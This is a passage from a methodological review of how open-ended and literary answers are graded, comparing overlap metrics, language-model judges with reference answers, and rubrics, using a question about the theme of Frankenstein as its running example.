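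*MORQA* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test of what extra references do, because several medical experts answered the same patients' questions. Two model judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, received between zero and three of these answers as references, and their scores were compared with doctors' ratings. The doctors could see the references but were free to disagree with them. WoundcareVQA contains questions about wounds and DermaVQA questions about skin conditions, both with photographs. Each figure below is the average of three correlation measures.

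| Dataset and judge | No reference | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WoundcareVQA, GPT-4o | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| WoundcareVQA, Gemini | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| DermaVQA, GPT-4o | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| DermaVQA, Gemini | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.41 |

For wounds, every extra reference helped. For skin conditions, the first reference more than doubled the correlation, but GPT-4o did slightly worse with each one after that, and Gemini did worse with three than with two. Yim and colleagues suggest this is because the DermaVQA references vary so much, sometimes giving several different answers to one question. If so, extra references may help least where experts disagree most, and the theme question is more like DermaVQA in this respect. The experiment did not vary the number of references for overlap metrics, so it did not test whether they follow the same pattern.

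A second experiment in the same paper did include overlap metrics. The researchers held back one expert's answer to each wound question and scored it against the other two experts' answers. In English, the experts' answers averaged 0.44 on ROUGE-L, although the experts accepted 97.5% of one another's answers. GPT-4o's answers averaged 0.45 on ROUGE-L but 0.86 in the experts' ratings. The mismatch was much larger in Chinese, where the experts averaged 0.23 on ROUGE-L and GPT-4o averaged 0.50, while their human scores were 0.98 and 0.66. The comparison favours GPT-4o a little, since its answers had three references to match and the experts' had two, but the margin in Chinese is too large for ROUGE-L to be measuring the quality of the medical advice.

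### Longer answers

Longer answers give a metric more words to count, but many of the matches are accidental. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) showed this in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* using ELI5, a collection of questions and paragraph-long answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". They built a system that topped the public leaderboard, then examined the metric behind the ranking by submitting answers that made no attempt to answer the question. The scores below are ROUGE-L out of 100 on the validation questions.

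| Answer | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| A random answer to some other question | 16.2 |
| The question, copied five times | 20.0 |
| RAG, an earlier system | 16.1 |
| BART + DPR, an earlier system | 18.5 |
| Their own system | 24.4 |
| The longest human answer, scored against the other human answers | 21.2 |

A copy of the question scored higher on ROUGE-L than two serious systems, partly because it contains the names and topics that any answer is likely to mention, and partly because longer answers tend to score higher on this dataset. The new system also scored higher than the human answers, but volunteers who compared the two directly preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14%.

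ELI5 has about 12 human answers per question, and they overlap so little because people on Reddit can read the earlier answers and may want to add a different perspective, as Krishna and colleagues point out. A critic writing about *Frankenstein* has the same motive, since there is little point in repeating a published reading.

Later work supports their scepticism. In *LFQA-E*, Fan, Ling and colleagues (2024) asked annotators with relevant training to compare pairs of long answers with a reference and choose the better one or declare a tie. ROUGE made the same choice 55.5% of the time in English and 49.7% in Chinese. Another group of people agreed with the annotators 73.3% of the time in English. In Chinese, a rule based only on length agreed with them 52.6% of the time, more often than ROUGE did.

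ROUGE can still detect an answer to the wrong question. *RECOM* (2026) tested five models on questions from Reddit, with several reference answers for each question. The models had ROUGE-L scores between 16.7% and 21.8%, but their answers scored only 11.7% to 12.8% when paired with the wrong questions. The metrics barely separated the models, though, and the top model changed from Falcon3-10B to Qwen2.5-7B when the metric counted pairs of words instead of single words.

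### Tests on novels

NarrativeQA is the closest large benchmark to the running example, but its questions are mostly about plot. In *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge*, Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues (2017) categorized a sample of 300 questions. About 31% asked for a person, 25% for a description and 10% for a place, and no category covered themes. Even so, when the researchers scored one human answer to a question against the other, ROUGE-L was only 57 out of 100, although both people had read the same plot summary.

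In *LiteraryQA*, Bonomo, Gioffré and Navigli (2025) cleaned up the benchmark and tested which metrics agree with human readers. They removed films, plays, non-narrative texts and books with the wrong summary from the 355 works in the test set. They then had a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, correct faulty questions and answers. They deleted duplicates and any item in which the model had changed both the question and an answer. This left 138 books and 3,785 questions.

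They gave 500 of these questions to seven language models. Two of the researchers scored all 3,500 answers from 1 to 5 and compared the human ranking of the models with each metric's ranking using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The table also includes Prometheus 2, a small language model trained to grade answers.

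| Metric | Information available | Kendall's tau | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | references | 0.06 | −0.24 to 0.43 |
| Token F1 | references | 0.06 | −0.24 to 0.39 |
| ROUGE-L | references | 0.06 | −0.24 to 0.39 |
| BERTScore | references | 0.07 | −0.24 to 0.43 |
| METEOR | references | 0.44 | 0.14 to 0.81 |
| Prometheus 2 | references | 0.45 | −0.05 to 0.88 |
| Prometheus 2 | references and book summary | 0.69 | 0.33 to 0.98 |

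The rankings by exact match, F1, ROUGE-L and BERTScore were almost unrelated to the human ranking. Seven models give only 21 pairs to compare, so the intervals are very wide. They overlap too much to tell from the table whether Prometheus 2 is better than METEOR when both are given only the reference answers. Of the two, only METEOR has an interval that excludes zero.

The two annotators scored each answer twice, once with only the references and once with the book summary as well. Bonomo and colleagues report the overlap metrics only for the first setting, which is easier for those metrics because people were also judging agreement with the references. Most of the metrics still failed. For Prometheus 2, the human scores appear to change with the setting, so the rise from 0.45 to 0.69 may come partly from the annotators having the summary, not only from the judge having it.

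The metrics also ranked individual models differently. On the full benchmark, ROUGE-L ranked NExtLong-8B first and Claude 3.5 Haiku sixth. On a sample of the answers, Prometheus 2 ranked Haiku first and NExtLong-8B last. Answer length may partly explain this difference. The references average about four words, and the ROUGE-L and F1 scores of Haiku's answers fell sharply as the difference in length from the reference grew.

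Haiku's scores may have improved because Haiku itself corrected the references, which could have moved some of them closer to its own wording. On the same 138 books, its ROUGE-L rose from 0.217 before the corrections to 0.253 after them, while that of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite went from 0.229 to 0.230. Bonomo and colleagues take the improvement as a sign of cleaner data, but cleaner data should have helped both models.

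Answers about themes should be harder to score than these. The guidelines for *LiteraryQA* require a question to be unambiguous and an answer to give "a single, precise response", which would exclude the question about *Frankenstein*. Its scoring scale also reserves the top mark for an answer that matches or paraphrases a reference, so B could not get full marks even from a person who thought it the best reading of the book. If overlap metrics rank models this badly on questions with one agreed answer, we have little reason to trust them on questions whose answers differ in substance.

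### Where overlap works

Some studies find much better results for overlap metrics. In *CUS-QA* (2025), a set of questions that depend on local knowledge, BLEU (a machine translation metric that counts shared runs of words) and ROUGE-L both correlated above 0.85 with human judgements of correctness when whole systems were compared on text questions. BERTScore did worse than either. *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (2025) also found that ROUGE tracked human ratings of factual accuracy better than BERTScore did, because it picks up names and places that recur in a story. A correct answer about who did something usually has to contain the person's name, so counting shared words is a reasonable way to check for it.

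The best counterexample comes from law, where answers are long and require argument. In *BenGER* (2026), which tests legal reasoning in German, BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR correlated at about 0.7 with human grades on 45 solutions. The graders did not know who or what had written each solution, but they used the same reference solution as the metrics, so some correlation is to be expected, as the paper acknowledges. Legal solutions probably also share more vocabulary than literary readings do, because they have to name the relevant provisions and apply their terms.

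Neither condition holds for the theme question. A good answer doesn't have to contain any particular word, and a fair human grader would not mark against a single reading. Word matching is more useful there for checking evidence, since a program can search the novel for any phrase a candidate quotes.

Evaluators still report overlap scores, but often alongside other measures. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports BLEU and ROUGE for 737 free-text answers but relies mainly on a model judge. *Narrative Knowledge Weaver* (2026), which covers film scripts and children's stories, has a model judge compare each answer with the reference five times. The judge's instructions allow different wording as long as the facts match the reference. These instructions would probably be enough to pass A and fail C, but B and D would still be wrong.

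## Using a language model to grade against an ideal answer

A language model can usually classify "ambition without limits destroys people" and "the danger of unchecked ambition" as nearly the same claim, and a warning about piracy as a different one. Candidates A and C should therefore be easy for a model judge to grade. B and D are harder because their grades depend on how the evaluator instructs the judge to use the reference.

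### What the judge receives and returns

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, write the procedure as

v = LLM(q, r, c),

where q is the question, r the reference, c the candidate and v the verdict. The evaluator puts all three into a prompt with grading instructions, and sometimes adds the source text.

The judge's verdict can be right or wrong, or a number. In *SENECA* (2026), the judge rates from 0 to 100 how consistent the candidate is with the reference. If there are several references, the evaluator keeps the highest rating. A rating above 70 counts as correct. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) uses the judge mostly as a fallback. On search questions, a program first checks for an exact match, and the judge grades only the answers that fail.

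A language model judge can be stricter than people when it grades against an official answer. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the researchers checked a judge's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The judge rejected 15% of the answers they accepted, and accepted only 3% of those they rejected. It could reject an answer that was consistent with the official one but less specific.

### Two ways to use the reference

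Under the mathematics prompt in *Self-Retrospection Distillation*, the judge decides whether an answer is "scientifically correct and equivalent to the reference answer". A judge that perfectly followed a similar instruction for *Frankenstein* would fail B, even if it thought B an excellent reading, because B isn't equivalent to the reference. The evaluator can instead tell the judge that the reference is one example of a good answer, and that it should pass any answer the novel supports.

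| Instruction | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the reference | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| The reference is one example | pass | pass | fail | pass |

The second row is what the evaluator wants, but it requires a judge that can tell whether the novel supports a reading. *SoK* (2026), a survey of ways to grade legal answers, reports that judges without a reference agree with experts only on questions the judges can answer themselves. When open models graded solutions to German criminal-law cases without a sample solution or a rubric, the correlations were near zero. *Frankenstein* is a favourable case because a model's training data probably include a great deal of criticism of it. They would include less about an obscure novel.

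Judges may also penalise valid solutions that differ from the reference, which *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) calls "solution fixation bias". For example, according to *SoK*, the judge in the German legal benchmark BenGER disagreed with human graders most about presentation and about results reached by different reasoning from the reference solution's.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how much a reference can harm a judge's grading. They had a judge look for errors in summaries of news articles in which people had already marked the wrong sentences. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty sentences that the judge flags and the share of sound sentences that it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5.

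| Shown with the summary | Balanced accuracy | Sound sentences wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.565 | 80% |
| A reference summary | 0.552 | 85% |
| The article | 0.769 | 31% |
| The article and a reference summary | 0.618 | 70% |

Giving the judge a correct, human-written reference summary along with the article undid most of the benefit of providing the article. Kumar and colleagues think this is because good summaries select different facts. If a true sentence reports something that the reference leaves out, the judge treats it as unsupported, even when the article confirms it.

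On questions with a single correct answer, the reference helped. A judge given the reference answer scored 0.919, compared with 0.852 for a judge given background facts, and a judge given both did better than one given only the facts. The researchers conclude that a reference helps when it is the only acceptable answer and does harm when it is one of many. The theme question has many acceptable answers. But the summary result comes from one judge model and one collection of articles, and finding errors in a summary is a different task from grading an interpretation. An evaluator can test whether the reference does harm here by having the judge grade B with and without it.

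These results also suggest giving the judge the novel itself, though a complete novel may be too long to help much. In the LiteraryQA test, a judge's ranking of models came closer to the human ranking when the judge had a summary of the book. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, supplying the source barely helped on long documents, raising balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. On shorter sources, a judge given just the sentences most similar to each claim, which made up 11% of the text, found 98% as many errors as it did with the full source.

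That shortcut is risky for a theme. A search for the passages closest to B would find Victor's admission on the glacier that a creator has duties to his creature, but it could easily miss his dying claim that his duties to his own species came first, or evidence for B in scenes that never mention duty.

Another option is to give the judge several sample answers of different quality. *MinosEval* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates questions that call for particular facts from those that do not, and puts one about the themes of Poe's "The Raven" in the second group. For that group, a model writes sample answers at five levels of quality, and the judge uses them as a guide when ranking the candidates. On a set of 683 Chinese questions of both kinds, the complete method reached a Kendall's tau of 0.45 with human rankings, compared with 0.41 for a judge ranking without such help. On another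 set of 405, the gain was under 0.01. If all five samples discussed ambition, they could make B look even more out of place.

Sample answers can also shift a model's scores across the whole scale. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a language model that graded financial advice and scored unrelated answers differently after the researchers added one example of a 4-point response.

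### When the judge ignores the reference

Judge models sometimes grade by what they learned in training instead of by the reference. Lee and colleagues replaced correct references with wrong ones and wrote candidate answers to match. They told the judge to grade by the reference, so it should have accepted candidates that agreed with the wrong reference and rejected the true answer. On science questions with randomly swapped references, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, mostly because it rejected candidates that matched the reference. When the swapped reference agreed with what the judge had learned in training, accuracy barely fell.

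Lee and colleagues describe this as a general weakness that prompting does not fix, but their table shows large differences between models. GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3% on the same test. Qwen-3-30B fell from 98.6% to 49.3%, while the version that reasons before answering fell from 99.0% to 85.2%. Later models may follow references even more closely. That helps on factual questions, but a judge told to match the reference will then reject B more reliably.

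References also make judges agree more often. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), the average agreement between pairs of 11 open models rose from 76.6% to 81.4% when they had a reference. Higher agreement alone doesn't show that the judges are accurate, since all 11 could make the same mistake, such as failing B for not mentioning ambition.

### Sorting answers by their relation to the reference

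A judge limited to "match" and "no match" has no label for a good answer that differs from the reference. The eight classes of Yotkova and colleagues let a grader who knows the novel label A equivalent, B and D alternative-correct, and C invalid. "Ambition" alone would be partial, because it names the subject of the reference without its warning. An answer that gives the reference and correctly adds that Victor abandons his creature would be overinclusive-valid, and one that wrongly adds that Victor raises the creature would be overinclusive-invalid.

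Yotkova and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme allows only one class per answer. If a candidate gives B and supports it with the false claim about the creature's upbringing, the grader can credit the reading or record the error, but not both.

Their automatic metric, Context-Aware Precision (CAP), has more trouble with B. It first turns the reference and the candidate into full statements, such as "The theme of *Frankenstein* is the danger of unchecked ambition." A small language model then estimates the probability that one statement follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. For statements x and y, the score in one direction is

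D(x → y) = P(y follows from x) + 0.3 × P(neither),

and the two directions combine as

CAP = 0.85 × D(reference → candidate) + 0.15 × D(candidate → reference).

Suppose the model gives B a probability of 0.8 for "neither" and 0.2 for "contradicts" in both directions. B then scores 0.24. Now suppose the model gives the one-word answer "ambition" a probability of 0.9 for following from the reference and 0.1 for "neither", and the two probabilities are swapped in the other direction. "Ambition" then scores 0.85 × 0.93 + 0.15 × 0.37, or about 0.85. The formula measures whether the candidate follows from the reference, and an answer that gives a different reading does not follow from it.

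The real scores show the same pattern. In the human-labelled examples, partial answers averaged 78 out of 100 and invalid ones 15. Alternative-correct answers averaged only 32, although the scheme counts them as fully correct. CAP still ranked the classes much better than BLEU, ROUGE-L or BERTScore did, so the problem affects methods that compare meanings as well as those that compare words.

Such answers are common even in subjects with settled facts. People sorted GPT-4o's answers to about 1,000 questions, mostly from school and university tests, and classed 24% as alternative-correct. The figure for Gemini 2.0 Flash was 10%.

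### Consulting facts outside the reference

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* proposes a grader called FactForm, which looks for other evidence when an answer does not match the reference. A language model first writes up to three Wikipedia searches based on the question and condenses the results into a short note. It does not see the candidate answer at this stage, so the answer cannot influence which evidence it finds. The judge then receives the question, references, note and candidate answer, and fills in a fixed form, which a program converts into a score.

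| Result | Form score |
|---|---|
| The answer matches a reference | 1 |
| It differs, and the note supports it | 1 |
| It differs, and the note contradicts it | 0 |
| It differs, the note does not settle it, and the judge thinks it correct | 0.75 |
| The same, but the judge is unsure | 0.5 |
| The same, but the judge thinks it incorrect | 0 |

Partial and less specific answers have their own scores. A false statement about the thing asked multiplies the form score by 0.25. The final score is 0.9 times the form score plus 0.1 times h, where h is the judge's estimate of the probability that a careful fact-checker would accept the answer.

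The researchers tested FactForm on 998 new answers to factual questions and had people check 400 of them. They estimated that about 30% of the answers labeled incorrect in the dataset, based on its references, were actually correct. Correct answers lost an average of 0.08 points out of 1 under FactForm, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 under three judges that saw only the references. Wrong answers gained an average of 0.07 points under FactForm, about the same as under the most lenient of those judges, but only 0.03 under the strictest. The strictest judge was more accurate than FactForm on answers labeled correct in the dataset, so the extra evidence is most useful when the references are incomplete.

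An encyclopedia article would be weak evidence about a theme. Suppose the note on *Frankenstein* mentions a creator's responsibility but not isolation, and the judge accepts both readings with h at 0.9. B would score 0.99 and D would score 0.765, a difference due only to the encyclopedia's editors leaving out isolation. The note would in effect be a longer list of references, with the same kind of gaps.

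The novel is a better source, but "What is the theme?" doesn't identify a passage to check. The evaluator would have to use the candidate's own claim to search for evidence, and would lose FactForm's safeguard against evidence chosen to suit the answer. A second search, for passages that count against the claim, would partly correct for this. For B, the two searches together should find both the speech on the glacier and the deathbed speech, while for C the first search would find nothing.

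Even then, the judge would have to decide how well the passages support the reading. The experts' verdicts on each reading may be the closest equivalent to an outside fact, and the evaluator can collect them when sorting the questions. People would still have to judge any new readings.

### The LALA benchmark

*The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest test of grading literary analysis against ideal answers. Seven linguists, two philosophers and two literary scholars wrote 236 questions about language, logic and literature, each with an ideal answer. Seventeen models answered the questions, and six of these experts marked the 4,012 answers, each of which received one score. Scores ranged from 0 to 2, based on how fully an answer covered the ideal one and whether it was accurate and relevant.

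Two model judges, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller Qwen3 14B, graded a different set of responses using the same scale and ideal answers. The researchers had the questions for this set reworded, with up to ten versions of each, to test whether the results would hold. The set contains 36,227 responses to 222 questions. The figures below are percentages of the maximum score on those questions.

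| | Humans | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.3 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 64.4 | 52.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.9 | 56.0 |
| Average of all 17 models | 39.7 | 33.4 |
| Literary analysis, all models | 35.1 | 26.0 |

Humans and Sol ranked the 17 models almost identically, with a rank correlation (Spearman's rho) of 0.988. They agreed on which model was better in 132 of the 136 pairs. Two of the models were trained only to predict text and came last by a wide margin, but the correlation was still 0.982 without them.

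Agreement on single questions was much weaker. The human score for a model's answer correlated at 0.619 with Sol's average score for the same model's answers to the reworded versions. The two scores differed by at least one point, half the scale, in 20.7% of cases. Because humans and Sol marked different answers, it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the marking. On one question classed partly as literary analysis, humans gave the models 88% on average and Sol gave them 2%. Qwen also gave a low score, 5%, so perhaps the rewording had changed the question's meaning.

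Foster and colleagues take the matching rankings as evidence that the comparisons do not depend heavily on one assessor's preferences. That seems fair for the overall order of the models. But the humans and Sol graded against the same ideal answers, so if an ideal answer leaves out a good reading, both would mark that reading down and their rankings could still match perfectly.

### Omission or a different reading

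Sol also scored the three criteria separately. On the 40 literary questions, the answers averaged 83.7% for relevance, 36.9% for accuracy and 27.6% for coverage of the ideal answer. Foster and colleagues suggest that models wrote relevant answers but often left out parts of the required analysis.

Many of them probably did, but the coverage score cannot show it. If the ideal answer to the theme question were about ambition, B would get 0 for coverage however well it argued its case. An answer that only described the novel's setting in the Alps would also get 0. Relevance doesn't separate these two answers well either, because both discuss the novel.

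Accuracy looks more useful. Sound alternative readings should score low on coverage but high on accuracy. Most of the answers scored low on both, so alternative readings are unlikely to explain most of the low marks. But Sol had the ideal answer when it scored accuracy, so it may have marked a different reading as inaccurate.

The marking rules leave the same doubt about the human scores. For literary questions with several reasonable interpretations, assessors checked whether an answer covered the points that the question's author considered necessary. The exception is about 50 questions whose ideal answer is only one of several possible answers, for which graders also had to judge the response against the question. Separate scores for those questions would help. A better test would be to take answers that covered few of the required points and ask experts who have not seen the ideal answers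 whether the literary text supports them.

For some questions, a grader rarely has to decide whether an answer omits a point or offers another reading. One question quotes Othello's speech beginning "Excellent wretch!" and asks how it shows his jealous suspicions of Desdemona. The ideal answer points out that he has no suspicions yet and that "wretch" was a term of affection. A reader can check both points, so an answer that accepts the question's premise is wrong. Humans gave the models 29% on average and Sol gave 9%.

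Even here, the ideal answer goes beyond those facts when it calls Othello's affection "total and unambiguous". He ends the speech by saying that if he stops loving her, "Chaos is come again", and a critic could reasonably read this as a warning of what follows. An answer that corrected the false premise and then made this argument would partly contradict the ideal answer without being wrong.

Another question asks models to show how "honest" in the same play comes to mean "unambiguous praise of the tragic hero". The characters mostly use the word to describe Iago, who is deceiving them, so a good answer should again reject the premise. Questions like these test whether a model reads closely, and a single ideal answer suits them much better than it suits the theme question.

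An ideal answer can include more than one reading. In one item, a speaker announces a long backstory, and the listener replies, "Drop the lore man." This could mean "tell me" or "leave it out", and only an answer that gives both meanings can earn full marks. DeepSeek R1 chose the second meaning, while Gemini chose the first and dismissed the other. Humans gave the 17 models a total of 4 of 34 possible points. Sol gave an average of 44% on the reworded versions, so it may have given partial credit for one meaning more often than the humans did.

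An evaluator could write an ideal answer for *Frankenstein* that lists ambition, care and isolation. But then B would lose marks for giving only one of them, even though the question asks for "the theme". Requiring every reading makes sense only when the question asks for them all, or when the ambiguity is the point, as it is with the lore.

The two model judges, Qwen and Sol, marked the same responses and gave identical scores to 66.5% of them. Qwen gave the higher score on 24.7% and the lower on 8.8%. In one question, Jane writes down a gardener's telephone number and asks Rob, who is wearing a bright blue shirt, where he got "this number". He says he picked it up in a vintage shop. The joke is that "number" can also mean an eye-catching piece of clothing. GPT-OSS 120B explained the joke with a vinyl record and a track number, neither of which is in the story. Qwen gave this answer full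 marks for explaining a double meaning, and Sol gave it 0.

Qwen accepted an invented explanation even though the ideal answer contained the correct one. An evaluator who loosens the instructions so that B and D can pass needs a judge that does not make this mistake, because a wrong reading of a novel can also be argued fluently from evidence that isn't in the book.

### Preference for the judge's own answers

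Sol ranked its own answers second among the 17 models, ahead of Gemini's, while humans ranked them third. It scored Fable's answers 10 points lower than humans did and Gemini's nearly 12 points lower, but its own only 4 points lower. This looks like self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour answers it wrote, but Sol and the humans marked different answers, as Foster and colleagues point out. Sol could also see the name of the model being judged in the record labels, though the human assessors could see the models' names too.

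*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) avoids the first problem by having a panel of models rank the same answers to medical questions. Every judge ranked its own answer 0.32 to 2.94 places higher than the other judges ranked it. The size of this gap was not related to the quality of the judges' answers.

Whether a judge seems to favor its own answers depends on the measure. One judge, Terra, scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did on a scale from 0 to 5, yet ranked them above 93.7% of their competitors. It probably scored all answers harshly, but its own less so. The study therefore relies mainly on ranks.

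Researchers dispute how much of this preference is bias. A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, and a judge that can't tell which answer is right may default to its own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore looks at cases where the judge's own answer is worse than a competitor's. It measures self-preference as the difference between how often the judge prefers its own answer and how often it prefers a similarly poor one by another model. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites an estimate by Roytburg and colleagues that roughly 90% of measured self-preference comes from judges' uncertainty on hard questions.

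That test works only on questions where one answer is known to be worse. If a judge prefers its own reading about ambition to another model's reading about care, no answer key can show that it chose the worse one. Uncertainty is also likely to be common on questions without a key, and a preference for familiar readings would distort the scores whatever its cause.

Hiding the models' names is an easy first step, since *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* found that labels naming an answer's author sway judges, but it doesn't remove preferences based on style. Leaving out each judge's scores for its own answers may not be enough either. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that earlier studies found that judges also favour models from their own family, even after partly adjusting for quality.

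### Preference for length

Many judges also give higher scores to longer answers. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) warns that this can penalise concise answers and reward padding. It also describes a bias towards answers that cite authorities, even when the citations are irrelevant or invented. For the theme question, both biases could lead a judge to score a long essay on ambition that cites made-up critics above a short, accurate statement of B.

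The bias varies between judges. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), three of the four models tested preferred longer responses, but Skywork did not. An evaluator can check a judge by padding A with repetition and seeing whether the score rises. Simply penalising length would be a mistake, because a longer answer that adds real evidence from the novel should score higher.

### Using several judges

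*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that the choice of judge model affected results more than any other design choice, and that design choices mattered more on subjective tasks. It recommends using more judges for highly subjective tasks. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, uses three judges from different developers and keeps the median score. If the judges give an essay 40, 45 and 80, it gets 45, so one judge's bias toward its own style has little effect. But if all three judges mark B down for departing from the reference, its median score will also be lower.

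*GPBam* also has its judges grade three control answers for each case: the reference solution, the reference solution to another case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. The first should score near the top and the other two near the bottom. For *Frankenstein*, the equivalents would be the stored answer about ambition, the theme of a different novel, and a plot summary. These controls would not detect a judge that rejects every reading except the stored one. The evaluator should therefore add a fourth control, a version of B or D that experts have already accepted, and check that it scores about as high as the reference.

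## Replacing the single answer with required points or answer choices

When a judge compares B with a stored answer about ambition, the evaluator needs special instructions and controls to stop the judge from marking B wrong. The evaluator can avoid that comparison by scoring how well an answer supports whatever interpretation it gives, or by writing several answers in advance and having the model choose one. Both methods keep a fixed scoring key without requiring a particular interpretation, though they can easily require one by accident.

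### A rubric that scores the argument

A rubric is a list of separately scored criteria, often with points. LALA's graders also used criteria, but one criterion was coverage of the ideal answer, so the choice of reading still affected the score. To leave the reading open, the evaluator has to change the question, because "What is the theme of *Frankenstein*?" can be answered with a short phrase that contains no argument to score. A better version is "State a theme of *Frankenstein* and defend it from the text", with a rubric like this one.

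| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| States a general claim that the novel develops, not just a subject or an event | 2 |
| Cites two relevant passages | 1 each |
| Explains how the passages support the claim | 3 |
| Discusses a passage that tells against the claim | 3 |
| Makes a false statement about the plot | −3 |

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the usual formula for combining the verdicts:

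score = (points earned − points deducted) ÷ (total of the positive points),

where a result below 0 counts as 0. This rubric has 10 positive points. Here is an answer that defends ambition.

> The novel shows that ambition without limits destroys the people close to the ambitious person. While Victor is making the creature, he neglects to write to his family. The creature later kills Victor's brother, best friend and wife. Victor neglected these people to make the creature that killed them, so their deaths come from his ambition and not from bad luck. Victor's dying words count against this, because he takes back his advice to "avoid ambition" and says that "another may succeed". But he has no example of anyone who did, and Walton, the other ambitious man in the book, survives by turning back.

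The next answer defends a creator's duty.

> The novel shows that people who create a life owe it care. On the night the creature comes to life, Victor runs out of the room because he cannot bear to look at him. When they meet on the glacier, Victor feels for the first time "what the duties of a creator towards his creature were". The creature's misery starts when Victor runs away, so the first passage shows Victor breaking the duty he recognises in the second. Victor's claim at the end that his duties to his own species came first counts against this reading, but he says it to justify refusing to make the creature a companion, not to justify leaving him on the first night.

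Both answers score 10 out of 10 because each makes a general claim, cites two passages, explains how they support the claim, addresses a passage that counts against it, and makes no plot errors. An essay on the danger of piracy would earn 2 points for its general claim but lose 3 for adding pirates to the plot, so it would get the minimum score of 0. Candidate A as it stands, "ambition without limits destroys people", would score only 2 because it offers no evidence.

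Teachers already mark essays this way. Sui and colleagues reproduce a rubric from a university world literature course. It gives 2 marks for the first "plausible claim" about the significance of a passage's features and 1 mark for each further claim, up to a total of 5. It doesn't list the claims, so the marker has to decide which are plausible. The rubric for *Frankenstein* likewise leaves the grader to decide whether a passage is relevant and whether an explanation works. These are smaller questions than whether B is a good reading, but they still require judgement.

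### How well graders agree on a criterion

The largest body of evidence on this approach comes from medicine. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Each conversation has its own rubric, and a model judge decides whether a response meets each criterion. The rubrics contain about 48,000 criteria in total (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, *Rubrics as Rewards*, 2025).

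*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts that 186 of the physicians gave on 34 of the criteria. Usually two physicians checked the same response against the same criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The model judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. Its macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met", was 0.709.

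Differences in how strict the physicians were explain little of their disagreement. The physician accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts and the criterion for 15.8%. The other 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, but real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect.

That last result suggests that graders can agree on whether an answer meets a criterion even when the question is open, which is encouraging for interpretive questions. An evaluator can also supply missing context, for example by naming the edition of *Frankenstein*. But even missing context explained only about 3% of the variation, so most of the disagreement would probably remain if the questions were clearer.

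### Criteria that bring back one reading

If the evaluator replaces "cites two relevant passages" with "describes how Victor's work harms his family", the answer about ambition still earns the points, but the answer about duty loses them for a reason unrelated to its argument. An evaluator can easily write a criterion like this without noticing, especially when starting from a reference answer.

A rubric can still tie the score to a single reference answer, as a sample from Gunjal and colleagues shows. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting cautiously with about 150. The rubric makes "about 150" an essential criterion worth 5 of the 22 positive points. A response that argued well for a different cautious dose would lose those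 points, just as it would if a judge compared it directly with the reference.

This may be what the evaluator wants in medicine. Gunjal and colleagues had language models write rubrics for training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. During training, a judge used the rubric for each answer to give the answer an overall rating. The table shows how models trained with different kinds of feedback scored on 1,000 HealthBench conversations kept out of training.

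| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The question and answer only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Gunjal and colleagues conclude that rubrics work best when they draw on expert knowledge. The comparison favours rubrics somewhat, because HealthBench also scores with rubrics. But the gain from 32.0% to 35.9% shows that the content of a reference answer carries over into the criteria. An evaluator has to prevent this when the reference is only one of several good readings.

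Leaving all content out of a rubric also causes problems. In the same study, a fixed list of general criteria worked less well than criteria written for each question, because it missed what the particular question required. The rubric for *Frankenstein* has this weakness, since it would fit any novel. A sensible compromise is to make the factual criteria specific and keep the interpretive ones general. The evaluator could list common mistakes about the plot, such as the creature strangling Victor, without prescribing a theme.

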